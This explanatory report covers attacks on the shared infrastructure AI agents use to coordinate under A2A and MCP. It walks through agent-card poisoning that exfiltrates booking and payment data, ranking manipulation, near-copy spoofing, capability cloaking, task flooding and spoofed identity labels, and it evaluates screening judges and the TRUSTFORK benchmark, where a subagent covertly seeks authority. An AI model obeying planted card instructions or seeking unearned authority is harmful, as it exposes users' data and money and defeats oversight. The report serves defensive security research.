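# Attacks on the shared infrastructure that AI agents use to coordinate

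## How AI agents find one another, exchange messages and share tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or sending a payment, and carries them out through other software. Some jobs involve several agents, often from different companies, which need to find one another, hand over work and get access to tools. The components they share for this make up the coordination layer. These include the published descriptions of what each agent can do, the messages between agents, and the registries, which are shared catalogues of agents, tools or skills. They also include the orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. An attacker who tampers with one of these components can mislead agents that are working correctly.

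### The two protocols and who runs them

Two open standards cover much of how AI agents communicate and use tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, governs how one agent delegates work to another. Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, governs how a model connects to tools and data. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) distinguishes the two by what the caller can see. In A2A, the other agent is opaque to the caller, which receives a description of it, a task number and the states the task passes through, but never sees its tools, memory, model or plan. An agent that accepts a task over A2A will often call MCP tools to complete it.

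MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body for agent standards. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, formed it in December 2025 with contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic donated MCP at the founding. Google had donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A that August. Version 1.0 of A2A was frozen on 12 March 2026, and the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August.

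Both standards have also changed a good deal, which matters when reading older security research. Ghumare considers almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including Ghumare's own, wrong in the details of individual fields. MCP had its largest revision in July 2026. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes two main changes: servers no longer have to store session information between requests, and clients must now check which authorisation service issued a response.

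MCP is widely used. By December 2025 it had over 97 million monthly downloads of its developer kits and 10,000 active servers, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). A2A's use is less clear. More than 150 organisations back it, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), but Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, counts five users among 22 AI firms. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected only 310 A2A agent descriptions. Backing a standard takes a company little effort, and a probe of public domains misses agents inside corporate networks, so neither the number of backers nor the number of descriptions is a good measure of use.

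### Booking a trip

Suppose someone asks a travel assistant for three nights in Lisbon in March, flights included, for under €900. The assistant, an orchestrator, splits the request into a flight, a hotel room and a payment, and needs an agent from a different outside company for each. The user is already trusting the orchestrator to pursue the trip as requested.

The orchestrator first needs agents' addresses, and A2A does not prescribe where they come from. A developer may have entered them beforehand, or the orchestrator may look at a fixed path on a company's web domain or query a registry. A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery*, part of the project's 2025 documentation, noted that A2A had no standard interface for registries. The *ARD Specification* is one attempt at a common way to search catalogues of agents, tools and MCP servers. If the orchestrator uses a registry, it trusts that the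 entry under a hotel chain's name leads to that chain and that the registry has not omitted better candidates or listed them far down.

The orchestrator fetches an agent card from each address. The card is a machine-readable file in which an A2A agent provides its name, skills and address. Version 1.0 of the protocol defines 14 fields for the card and requires 8 of them. The table follows the field list in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, and the last column shows which fields Guirao Aguilera and colleagues judge to contain natural language that a model reads.

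| Field | Required | Contents | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | Name of the agent | Yes |
| `description` | Yes | What the agent is for | Yes |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | Addresses and connection methods, in order of preference | No |
| `version` | Yes | Version of the agent | No |
| `capabilities` | Yes | Optional protocol features the agent supports | No |
| `defaultInputModes` | Yes | Media types it accepts | No |
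| `defaultOutputModes` | Yes | Media types it returns | No |
| `skills` | Yes | List of things the agent can do | Yes |
| `provider` | No | Organisation behind the agent, with its web address | Yes |
| `documentationUrl` | No | Link to further documentation | No |
| `securitySchemes` | No | Ways for a caller to authenticate | No |
| `securityRequirements` | No | Which of those the caller must use | No |
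| `signatures` | No | Cryptographic signatures over the card | No |
| `iconUrl` | No | Link to an icon | No |

Most of a card's prose is in `skills`. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and a set of keywords, and may include sample requests. Ghumare compares those samples to product copy, because an orchestrator reads the skills when it decides whether to send an agent any work. The last column probably understates how much prose a card can hold, because Google Cloud's reference also has optional description strings in `capabilities` (for protocol extensions) and `securitySchemes`. Anyone who screens cards needs to check those too.

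To choose a hotel agent, the orchestrator copies the free-text fields of the candidate cards into its context window, which is the text a model uses to produce its next output, and the model picks an agent on that basis. No human reviews the choice. The agent card is the shared component at this step, and the orchestrator trusts that its description is true. The protocol provides no way to test this. A signature can show who published a card and that nobody has changed it since, but a correctly signed card can still describe its agent inaccurately.

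The orchestrator then picks the first interface on the card's list that it supports and sends the hotel agent the dates and the number of guests. The hotel agent can answer directly or open a task, with an identifier that its own server generates. The task moves through fixed states such as submitted, working and completed. If the hotel agent needs the guests' names, it puts the task into a waiting state and sends a message asking for them. The booking itself should come back as an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* reserves messages for communication and artifacts for results. This separation helps software sort what arrives, though the orchestrator's model may well read both. In this step, the orchestrator trusts that the reply comes from the agent it selected and was not changed on the way, and the hotel agent makes the same assumptions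 about the request.

To find a fare, the flight agent uses MCP. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the American signals-intelligence agency, also uses travel planning as an example to show how a request is handled. The model determines what is needed and writes a structured request. A client library translates this into an MCP message. An MCP server matches the message to one of its tools, the tool runs, and the result returns by the same path. The model's only information about what a tool does is its tool description, a text that explains the tool's purpose and how to call it. So the flight agent relies on the description when it picks a fare-search tool and on the tool's output when it reports a price. The NSA lists this implicit trust, where one agent treats another's output as valid without checking it, among the main risks of MCP systems. Authentication is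 optional in MCP, and the NSA found that many implementations leave it out.

The orchestrator then sends the payment agent an amount and a payee. Because A2A agents are opaque to one another, the payment agent cannot inspect the hotel agent to check whether the room costs €410. It has the orchestrator's figure, which came from the hotel agent's artifact. A false figure that enters at the hotel stage therefore reaches the payment agent as a routine instruction from the party it works for. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, describes a general pattern in which an attack can enter across one trust boundary, corrupt something else, and do its damage at a third place.

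Finally, the orchestrator combines the confirmations into an itinerary, which the user trusts to match what the agents did. Agents often reach their language models through an intermediary, a shared service that passes requests and responses between an agent and another agent or model. An intermediary may have taken part in every step without appearing in the itinerary, and an agent that uses one trusts it to pass on the model's answers unchanged.

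### Why descriptions and messages are points of attack

A prompt injection is text that a model should treat as data but instead follows as an instruction. For example, a hotel review might contain a sentence addressed to AI assistants, and an assistant that reads the review might do what the sentence asks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists prompt injection among the key ways to attack agents.

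The weakness arises because a language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), including the developer's rules, the user's request, the hotel's card and the output of a fare search. Special markers can show where each part begins, and developers train models to give more weight to some parts than to others, but this learned tendency can fail on wording unlike anything in training. Database developers largely solved a similar problem by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle*, a security company's account of attacks on agent cards, also attributes the weakness to models' difficulty in telling trusted input from untrusted input.

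Telling the model to ignore instructions in outside text does not solve the problem, because agents need some of that text to guide them. A tool description has to explain how to call the tool. An agent card is meant to influence which agent the orchestrator picks, and a message from the hotel agent asking for the guests' names is a legitimate request. The model has to judge which influence is proper, and an attacker can write text that the model wrongly accepts. Some attacks contain no instructions, since a false claim about accuracy can be enough to get an agent selected.

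Guirao Aguilera and colleagues place the trust boundary at the moment the card's text enters the orchestrator's context window. The attacker's words reach the model at that point, before the orchestrator contacts the agent they describe. A check that runs only when the orchestrator calls the hotel agent comes too late to protect the choice of agent.

### Why honest agents follow a mediator

Some groups of agents also depend on a mediator, a trusted party that coordinates them by recommending an action to each one. Traffic lights do this for drivers. It is in a driver's interest to go on green because drivers on the cross street have a red light and will probably stop.

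In the travel example, suppose the flight agent can arrange arrival on Thursday or Friday, and the hotel agent can start the booking on either day. Neither can see what the other has available. If each picks a day by tossing a coin, they disagree half the time, and the traveller either pays for an empty room or arrives without one. A mediator that recommends Friday to both prevents the mismatch. Each agent does best to follow the recommendation, as long as it could not gain by being the only one to ignore it. An orchestrator often also acts as the mediator by giving every agent the same dates.

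A mediator's recommendation is valuable because it contains information the agent lacks, which is also why the agent often cannot check it. If the mediator tells the flight agent to book for Thursday and the hotel agent to book for Friday, both agents can follow advice that seems sensible and still end up with bookings that don't match.

### Where an attacker can stand

The published attacks make different assumptions about what the attacker controls. Three positions cover most of them.

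A false participant joins the system as an agent or tool provider under a false identity or description, like the bogus hotel agent in the Lisbon case. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider this easy to do because the attacker only has to register a domain and publish a card in the correct format, without breaking into anything or knowing the orchestrator's internal instructions. They consider the takeover of a genuine provider's domain more serious because the attacker then inherits any approval the provider had earned. In both cases, the agent receives work only if the orchestrator selects it.

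An attacker in transit alters the messages between participants without tampering with the participants themselves, for example by changing the payee on the hotel's invoice. Encryption protects each connection from outsiders, but an intermediary at the end of a connection can read and change the traffic unless the sender has added further protection. The NSA noted in May 2026 that MCP relies on connection encryption and does not itself check the integrity of messages. The changes McCaffrey describes in the July revision concern authorisation and do not include message signing.

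The most far-reaching position is control of a hub, which is any component that many agents depend on, such as an orchestrator, mediator, registry or router. Whoever controls a travel registry, whether as its operator or after a break-in, can send every assistant that asks for a Lisbon hotel to the same wrong agent. The attacker does not need to forge anything, because the answer does come from the registry. Positions can overlap. An intermediary that serves thousands of agents is in transit for each of them and a hub for all of them. Results for one position do not necessarily apply to another. For instance, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues assume that the orchestrator is trustworthy, so their measurements do not apply to a compromised one.

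### How researchers count a successful attack

Most experiments in this field report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack meets the study's criterion for success. Researchers run the same kind of task *n* times with the attack in place, count the *k* runs that meet the criterion, and report *k*/*n*. The calculation is simple, but choosing the criterion takes judgment.

In a hypothetical experiment, an orchestrator books a hotel 100 times, choosing each time among three agents, one of which is bogus. It selects the bogus agent 60 times, sends it the guests' personal details 45 times and pays the attacker 10 times. The attack success rate is 60%, 45% or 10%, depending on whether success means selection, disclosure or theft. If thefts are counted only among the 60 bookings where the orchestrator chose the bogus agent, the rate is about 17%. The 60% should be compared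 with the roughly 33% expected if the orchestrator chose at random.

Published studies differ in these ways. Baek and colleagues examined 22 experimental studies with public code or data and found that the variety of metrics made results hard to compare. Most of those experiments tested single agents, so their rates are weak evidence about a chain like the Lisbon booking, where a later agent might catch the error or pass it on.

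Small samples also make measured theft rates imprecise. Ten thefts in 100 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 17%, at the 95% confidence level. Even a low success rate per attempt can be a serious risk, because an attacker who can publish one agent card can usually publish twenty. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *m* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. At 10% per attempt, the chance is 88% after 20 attempts. Repeated attempts against the same model are rarely independent, so the real figure could be well below that.

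## False descriptions of what an agent can do

An orchestrator usually chooses an outside agent based on its publisher's description. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* compares an agent card to a business card, because anyone can print one that describes them as a doctor.

The simplest abuse is exaggeration, where the card lists skills or accuracy that the agent lacks. An attacker can also embed instructions for the orchestrator's model in a card, or closely imitate a genuine agent's card to try to get some of that agent's work. In what researchers call capability cloaking, the card looks harmless but omits some of what the agent's software does.

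An agent that wins work this way receives whatever the orchestrator sends with the task, and its answer feeds into the rest of the job. In the Lisbon booking, a bogus hotel agent could keep the guests' details, quote a false price, or both.

### Winning work with words

In an early demonstration in 2025, a consultant at SpiderLabs, LevelBlue's research team, set up a host agent and four dummy agents on one machine. One repeated text, one reported the weather, and one converted currencies. The fourth was a rogue agent whose card described it as good at everything and included an instruction to give it priority. The consultant then asked what a pound was worth in dollars. In its written reasoning, the host's model identified the currency converter as the obvious specialist but still chose the rogue agent, citing its versatility and priority. An attacker could use this to return a slightly wrong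 exchange rate, which a user might never notice. This was a single proof of concept with hard-coded replies, and it doesn't show whether the boast or the instruction led the model to choose the rogue agent.

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) later tested the wording separately in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*. They duplicated the card of a flight-booking agent, changed one feature, and had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro choose an agent for 106 booking requests. The models chose the card with the shorter name 96.7% of the time. When one card repeated the same description three times, they chose it for 89.6% of the requests and never chose the original. The remaining requests went to the orchestrator's own agent. The models chose a positive description over a negative one about 98% of the time, and the more positive of two descriptions with a similar tone 84% of the time.

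The repetition result is the most worrying of these because the longer card contained no extra information. Preferring a positive description to a negative one is less obviously a mistake. Qiao and colleagues do not describe shuffling the order of the cards, so position could also have influenced the models' choices. Both models are now old, but *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found in preregistered studies of tool listings that two newer small OpenAI models gave checkable claims no more weight than plain praise.

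Cards written in good faith are a weak guide as well. *AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 search methods that rank agents by how well their descriptions match a task. It collected 9,759 real agents from public platforms such as OpenAI's GPT store, ran 20 promising candidates on each of about 3,000 concrete tasks, and used a language model to grade the results of 66,740 runs in total. With the best method, only about 38% of the agents at the top of the ranking could do the task, and this fell to 21% when the request described a general goal. The true shares may be somewhat higher, since capable agents outside the 20 candidates were never run.

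Brief trial runs improved the rankings substantially. An orchestrator could test a hotel agent the same way, by asking it for a few prices the orchestrator already knows. That should expose an incompetent agent, though probably not one that behaves well until it gets real work.

### Instructions inside a card

Embedded instructions can do harm before any outside agent receives a task. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), from a company that sells network-testing software, demonstrates this with a simulated hotel booking:

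1. The host agent downloads and stores the cards of all the remote agents it knows. The description on one of them contains hostile instructions.
2. A user asks for a hotel and supplies a name, a destination, dates and payment card details.
3. To plan the booking, the host gives its model the request, all the stored cards and a list of tools. One of those tools can send data to any web address.
4. The model's plan begins by sending the full booking request to an address that the card specifies. It then passes the booking to the hotel agent as normal.

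The user would probably not notice the theft, because the booking still goes ahead. Keysight reports no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the attack can work. It was possible because the host pasted the card into the planning prompt word for word and let the model send data anywhere. A list of permitted addresses would have blocked this theft even though the model was fooled. In *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a presentation on attacks against A2A systems, Cohen also blames placing outside card text among the orchestrator's instructions, and lists phishing and denial of service among the possible results.

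Models vary widely in how often they obey such instructions. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, planted them in marketplace descriptions of agents on CoralOS, a platform where agents can hire and pay one another. These descriptions play much the same role as A2A cards. Louck tested eight models 180 times each, with three versions of the attack. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Flash and Mistral followed the instructions in 99–100% of trials, GPT-4o in 68% and Llama-3.3-70B in 10%. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro did not follow them in any trial.

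Louck attributes the zeros to alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. That explanation doesn't fit Llama well, because Louck classes it as a model without such training, yet it obeyed far less often than GPT-4o. Zero successes in 180 trials could also occur with a true rate of up to about 2%. These models are well behind current ones, so the individual rates matter less than the spread between them. A developer who switches to a cheaper model may go from almost no risk to near-certain failure without changing anything else.

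### Near-copies, hidden functions and attacks on task handling

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested near-copies, capability cloaking and four attacks on how A2A systems handle tasks. They used the A2A project's official sample system, in which a host agent passes users' requests to three remote agents, and adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance. All four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each attack had 100 test cases per domain, except cloaking, which they measured by its effect on ordinary tasks.

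They then repeated four of the attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a production tool that filters a language model's inputs and outputs. The ranges below cover the three domains.

| Attack | What happens | What counts as success | Success rate | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Ten near-copies compete with a genuine card | The model picks any card except the genuine one | 82–83% | Not tested |
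| Capability cloaking | A remote agent behaves differently from its card | The system remains unaware | 100% | Not tested |
| Half-open task flooding | Many requests leave tasks waiting for further input | Waiting tasks exceed a threshold and disrupt service | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | A request makes two agents' work depend on each other | The system gives no final answer within the allowed steps | 100% | 66–73% |
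| Agent-side request forgery | A user gets a remote agent to open an internal address | A harmless marker comes back from that address | 100% | 23–48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | A remote agent puts active content in its output | Output with a harmless marker reaches the client | 100% | 91–94% |

These numbers look devastating, but several of the criteria are easy to meet. In the spoofing test, ten of the eleven cards are near-copies, so a model that picked at random would "fail" about 91% of the time. The measured 82%, an average over several models, is better than chance. Li and colleagues also varied the number of near-copies:

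| Near-copies | Expected from random choice | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 76% |
| 5 | 83% | 87% |
| 7 | 88% | 95% |
| 10 (main test) | 91% | 82% |

In a separate ranking test with ten near-copies, a near-copy ranked first 99% of the time. Because some results were above chance and others below, the experiment is decent evidence that models struggle to tell the cards apart, but weak evidence that they prefer near-copies.

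A model probably couldn't do much better, because some of the near-copies differ from the original only in a version number or a single character, and nothing in the text shows which card is genuine. Choosing wrongly may not matter in those cases. Only one of the nine kinds of alteration that Li and colleagues used changes the host address, so with most of the others, an orchestrator that picked the altered card would still contact the genuine agent. To recognise the right card, an orchestrator needs outside information, such as a list of known domains or a signature that shows who published the card.

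The cloaking result has a different weakness, which is that the test agent's output would have lowered the scores whether or not its card was deceptive. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by between 20% and 32%, from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. But the cloaked agent invented all its output, inflated the numbers and openly labelled the result as fabricated. A system that accepts such output lacks a basic check, but the test provides little evidence about cloaking as Li and colleagues define it, where an agent has extra functions that its card omits. For example, an agent that books a room correctly and also copies the guests' passport numbers would cause no loss of performance.

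The two attacks on availability exploit requests that can look ordinary. A hotel search without dates should make an agent stop and ask for them. Flooding works because nothing limits how many tasks one caller can leave waiting for a reply. Cycle overflow uses a trip in which the flight depends on the hotel and the hotel depends on the flight, which a traveller could request without meaning harm. Li and colleagues recommend a quota on each caller's waiting tasks, a limit on repeated rounds, and a check for circular dependencies.

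In the other two attacks, the host agent forwards harmful material but is not the target. In request forgery, the user attacks a remote agent that has access to internal systems. The marker is good evidence here because it shows that the agent opened the address. In script injection, a remote agent attacks the user. A marker in the output shows only that the content arrived, and a browser or app that removes scripts before display would still protect the user. Li and colleagues suggest that the host refuse internal addresses and strip active content from whatever it forwards.

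The guardrail helped most against request forgery, which Li and colleagues attribute to internal addresses being easy to recognise. Its position probably explains some of the poor results against other attacks. They placed it between the user and the system, where it could read requests and final answers but not the messages between agents. It might work better inside the system, although flooding would still be difficult to detect by checking one message at a time.

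The attacks also worked outside A2A. All six succeeded in 98–100% of trials on the Agent Network Protocol, another standard for communication between agents. Li and colleagues could reproduce three of them in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, and those three succeeded every time. Success rates this high across different systems suggest that the systems had no safeguard at the relevant point.

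### From a false claim to a wrong result

An orchestrator can choose the wrong agent and still reach the right answer if a later agent catches the mistake. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, measured how often that happens. They built pairs of tasks that differed only in one property the attacker controlled, such as whether an agent's card overstated an ability. For each pair, they recorded whether the deception had its immediate effect and, if so, whether it changed the final decision or record. The attacker was an ordinary participant with valid credentials.

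The tests of false capabilities covered three situations. In the first, an agent advertised a tool, data source or permission it did not have. In the second, a registry or other software dropped a restriction when it copied an agent's card. In the third, an agent exceeded the limits on its own card. In A2A systems, the deception had its immediate effect in 97.3% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the model. Of those cases, 80.7% to 83.3% went on to change the outcome, even though the agents could use tools to check what they received.

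The models were MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra, all much newer than those in A2ASecBench, so better models alone have evidently not solved the problem. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because the outcomes were simulated and the model that ran the agents also judged some of the results. The same flaw in the model could therefore affect both the agents' behavior and the judgments of it.

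Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks whether an agent has the authority to take its next action, and attaches any restrictions to the results it passes on. On finance tasks with MiniMax-M3, the guard cut the immediate success rate of false capability claims from 93.5% to 46.8%. The share of those successes that changed the outcome fell from 80.9% to 20.9%. Multiplying the two rates shows a large improvement, with false claims changing the outcome in about 10% of cases, down from about 76%. These figures are rough because the test used only 15 pairs of tasks.

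The guard reduced A2A task completion only slightly, from 98.0% to 96.7%. On BCS, a coordination service from Ant Group, the same kind of capability check reduced completion from 100% to 76.7%. If a guard rejects an agent and doesn't find a suitable replacement, the user gets no booking.

### What the public cards contain

Experiments with planted cards don't measure how common false cards are in the field. The best field measurement comes from a November 2026 study by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, which introduced a screening system called SECCARD. Two people independently labelled each of the 310 cards from the study's probe of 36.1 million domains as benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 cards and settled the other ten, all borderline between benign and suspicious, by discussion. The final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

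The malicious card advertised an agent for cryptocurrency analysis. Its description mixed ordinary marketing text with an instruction for other models to recommend the agent first. Even this card, the worst in the collection, was closer to unfair advertising than to theft, because it contained no request for anyone's data or money.

That is only partly reassuring, because the labels are based only on the text of the cards. Nobody tested what the agents did. A card with a sensible description of a hotel service would count as benign even if the agent behind it stole payment details. The collection also covers only public domains. Attackers may not yet have much reason to publish false cards, because there are so few public agents to imitate or compete with.

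Guirao Aguilera and colleagues used these cards and earlier research on prompt injection to derive ten classes of attack, which fall into three groups. The last column gives the recall of GPT-5.5, the best screening model, on real cards that the researchers altered to contain each attack.

| Group | Attack | What the attacker does | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate selection | Indirect injection | Includes explicit instructions to the orchestrator's model | 100% |
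| | Ranking manipulation | Uses unsupported claims or comparisons to gain preference | 100% |
| | Evaluator manipulation | Tries to influence an automated security check | 97% |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill deception | Advertises skills that differ from what the agent does | 98% |
| | Skill chaining | Lists harmless skills that become dangerous in combination | 98% |
| | Out-of-context skills | Adds skills that do not fit the agent's purpose | 95% |
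| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with unusual characters | 100% |
| | Context pollution | Buries harmful text in irrelevant material | 92% |
| | URL pivot | Leads the orchestrator to an unintended address | 93% |
| | Metadata gaps | Exploits missing or contradictory fields | 97% |

The high figure for skill deception needs careful interpretation. A screening model can detect that a claim is implausible or inconsistent with the rest of the card, but it has no way to check whether a plausible claim is true.

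### Screening cards by meaning

SECCARD screens a card before its text reaches the orchestrator. It first checks that the card has all the required fields, then applies fixed rules to detect warning signs such as disguised characters, suspicious addresses, unsupported superlatives and skills that do not match the description. A separate language model, the judge, assesses the card's meaning and intent. The judge has no tools or memory, so a card that fools it cannot make it send data. The judge was essential for the cryptocurrency card, which the fixed rules rated only as suspicious.

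To measure detection, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took 60 benign cards from their collection and made ten altered versions of each, one for each class of attack. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the originals. The recall is impressive, but the false-positive rate is much less certain because it reflects only one card out of 60. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 9%.

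The 310 cards from the public internet give a better idea of false alarms. Here the researchers counted the 27 suspicious cards and the 1 malicious card together as "untrusted". GPT-5.5 had a recall of 89.3%, which means 25 of the 28 untrusted cards, and a false-positive rate of 5.0%, or 14 of the 282 benign ones. It therefore raised 39 alarms, of which 25 were right:

25 / (25 + 14) = 64%

More than a third of the 39 alarms were about harmless cards, and at most one was about a card that the human reviewers considered malicious.

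The share of correct alarms would be even lower where untrusted cards are rarer. In a registry of 10,000 cards, 100 of them untrusted, GPT-5.5 would catch about 89 of the untrusted cards and flag about 490 harmless ones at the same rates, so only 15% of its alarms would be correct. An orchestrator that rejected every flagged card would exclude hundreds of honest providers, while human review of the flagged cards would mean reading nearly 600 of them.

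Two other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4, caught all 28 untrusted cards but flagged over 45% of the benign ones, which is too many for automatic rejection. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite caught 23 of the 28 and flagged only 2 benign cards. It may be a better choice than GPT-5.5 for a company that wants to reject cards without human review, although GPT-5.5 agreed more closely with the human labels overall. However, Gemini did much worse on the altered cards, catching 68.8% of them.

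The choice of judge mattered even more on a third set of 260 cards, which the researchers generated with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to cover all ten attacks at different levels of subtlety. With the same instructions and cards, recall ranged from 92.3% for GPT-5.5 to 25.8% for Mistral Nemo. The three small models that the researchers ran on their own hardware had the lowest recall, at 63.5% or below. Ranking manipulation, which the one malicious card in the wild used, was among the hardest attacks for several judges to detect. The recall figures mean little without the false-positive rates from the other two tests, because this set has no benign cards and a judge that called everything malicious would score 100%.

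All these test cards were fixed in advance, but a real attacker could revise a card until it passed. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work. They also did not test whether the altered cards would fool an orchestrator, so some of the attacks the judges missed may have been harmless.

Cards can also change after approval, for instance when an attacker takes over a trusted provider's domain, so an orchestrator needs to screen every new version before passing it to its model. The judges took between 1.1 and 16.9 seconds per card on average. This delay is acceptable if the orchestrator stores each verdict and repeats the check only when the text changes.

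## Spoofed identities and the authority they confer

Agents also display identity labels, such as their name, company or underlying model. An orchestrator that has already chosen its agents may use these labels to decide which agents can change files, spend money or check another agent's work. An attacker who spoofs a label can therefore gain authority within a job without claiming any extra skill.

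Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, call this power operational authority and divide it into four stages:

- **Scope:** which agent receives the work
- **Verification:** which agent the orchestrator trusts to check it
- **Adoption:** whose recommendation the orchestrator accepts
- **Execution:** which agent may carry out the change

In the Lisbon booking, one agent might be authorized to compare hotels while another verifies the price. Only an agent with execution authority can pay. If the same agent both verifies the price and pays, nobody else will catch a false price.

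Mao and colleagues' TRUSTFORK benchmark, released in September 2026, tests how labels affect these decisions. It uses three kinds of label: the name of the subagent's model, whether that model belongs to the orchestrator's family (models from the same developer), and the model's tier, either "frontier" for the strongest models or "efficient" for cheaper ones.

### One risky subagent among four

TRUSTFORK has 1,890 tasks, made from 63 versions of each of 30 scenarios. The scenarios involve dangers such as a malicious add-on, a web page with planted instructions or a corrupted memory file. In every task, an orchestrator manages four subagents. Three work for the user, and the fourth privately aims to ignore the risk, pursue the attack or seek more authority. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so a subagent it has authorised must make every change.

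Mao and colleagues tested 16 systems. Each combined one of eight models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, with one of three harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent and connects it to its subagents. Of 30,240 attempts, 27,826 were valid, meaning the orchestrator consulted as many subagents as the task required. A language model judged the results and, on a sample of 96 runs, agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time about whether the main failure had occurred.

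In one run, a user asked for more disk space and suggested using an installed cleaning tool that was harmful. The subagents' family labels were swapped. The orchestrator let a subagent falsely labelled as part of its own family run the cleanup, while the subagent that did belong to its family only inspected the tool. A third subagent checked the result after the deletion, and the orchestrator declared the job a success.

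### What changes when the labels change

With truthful family labels, the orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks. With reversed labels it did so in 74.6%, nearly three times as often. Labels had smaller effects on what happened next:

| Altered label | What the risky subagent gained | Truthful | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Received work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Family | Orchestrator adopted its response | 55.4% | 70.4% |
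| Family | Its response governed execution | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model | Received work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Model | Orchestrator adopted its response | 56.2% | 70.8% |
| Tier | Its response governed execution | 14.6% | 18.5% |

The tier label mostly affected the order in which the orchestrator consulted subagents. With the label reversed, the orchestrator called the risky subagent first in 33.9% of tasks, up from 12.3%, but the number of subagents it consulted stayed the same.

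The near-tripling should be read with some caution. Under truthful labels, the risky subagent received work in 62.3% of tasks, but the orchestrator obtained the risky response in only 25.9%. These figures are hard to reconcile and presumably rest on different definitions or sets of tasks. The models behind the labels can also change along with the labels, because the 63 versions of a scenario combine seven label settings, three private goals and three consultation rules, and each version has only one set of models. This happens in Mao and colleagues' side-by-side examples. Labels probably do matter, since altering the family or model label gave the risky subagent more work in every system they compared, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

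### When another response contradicts the risky one

The best-known result from TRUSTFORK is that orchestrators acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases even though another subagent had contradicted it. Mao and colleagues call this the captured authority rate:

captured authority rate = *k* / *n*

*n* is the number of runs in which other evidence contradicted the risky response, and *k* is the number of those runs in which the orchestrator still adopted that response or let the subagent behind it carry out the change. The 72.0% is the average of the 16 systems' rates, which ranged from 48.0% to 100%.

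The 72.0% rate excludes runs in which nothing contradicted the risky response. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, 48.8% of tasks produced no evidence against any response. In a separate count, authority persisted after a contradiction in 760 runs, or 2.7% of all valid runs. If both figures describe the same failure, the 72.0% is based on only about a thousand contradicted runs, or roughly 66 per system, so the rates for individual systems are imprecise.

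Acting on a risky response also doesn't always cause harm. In one run, Kimi-K3 treated a subagent's advice to copy an outside code repository as its main response, but then refused to make the copy and asked for a trustworthy address. Mao and colleagues measure harm separately, scoring the severity of the final state from 0 to 100. The score is an average severity, so 20 does not mean that 20% of runs ended badly.

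Captured authority rates and harm scores do not consistently rise and fall together. In the OpenCode harness, the two Kimi models had the highest captured authority rates (92.0% and 100%) but the lowest harm scores (12.6 and 13.6). In the OpenClaw harness, MiniMax-M2.5 had both a high captured authority rate (90.9%) and the highest harm score in the study (42.0). A low harm score is therefore weak evidence that an orchestrator handles disagreement well, because luck or a later refusal may have prevented the damage.

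Adopting unsafe recommendations makes harm more likely. Across the eight OpenCode systems, a dangerous action went ahead in 42.6% of tasks where the orchestrator adopted an unsafe recommendation, compared with 12.2% where it did not. Once a dangerous action was completed, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

Asking more subagents only partly reduced the risk. When one response recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Consulting all four subagents, instead of letting the orchestrator choose how many to ask, cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share of tasks in which the risk reached the final state fell by only five percentage points. One reason is that the extra responses often supported the risky one. The share of tasks with evidence in its favour rose from 39.0% to 64.5%, while the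 share with evidence against it rose from 16.2% to 35.2%.

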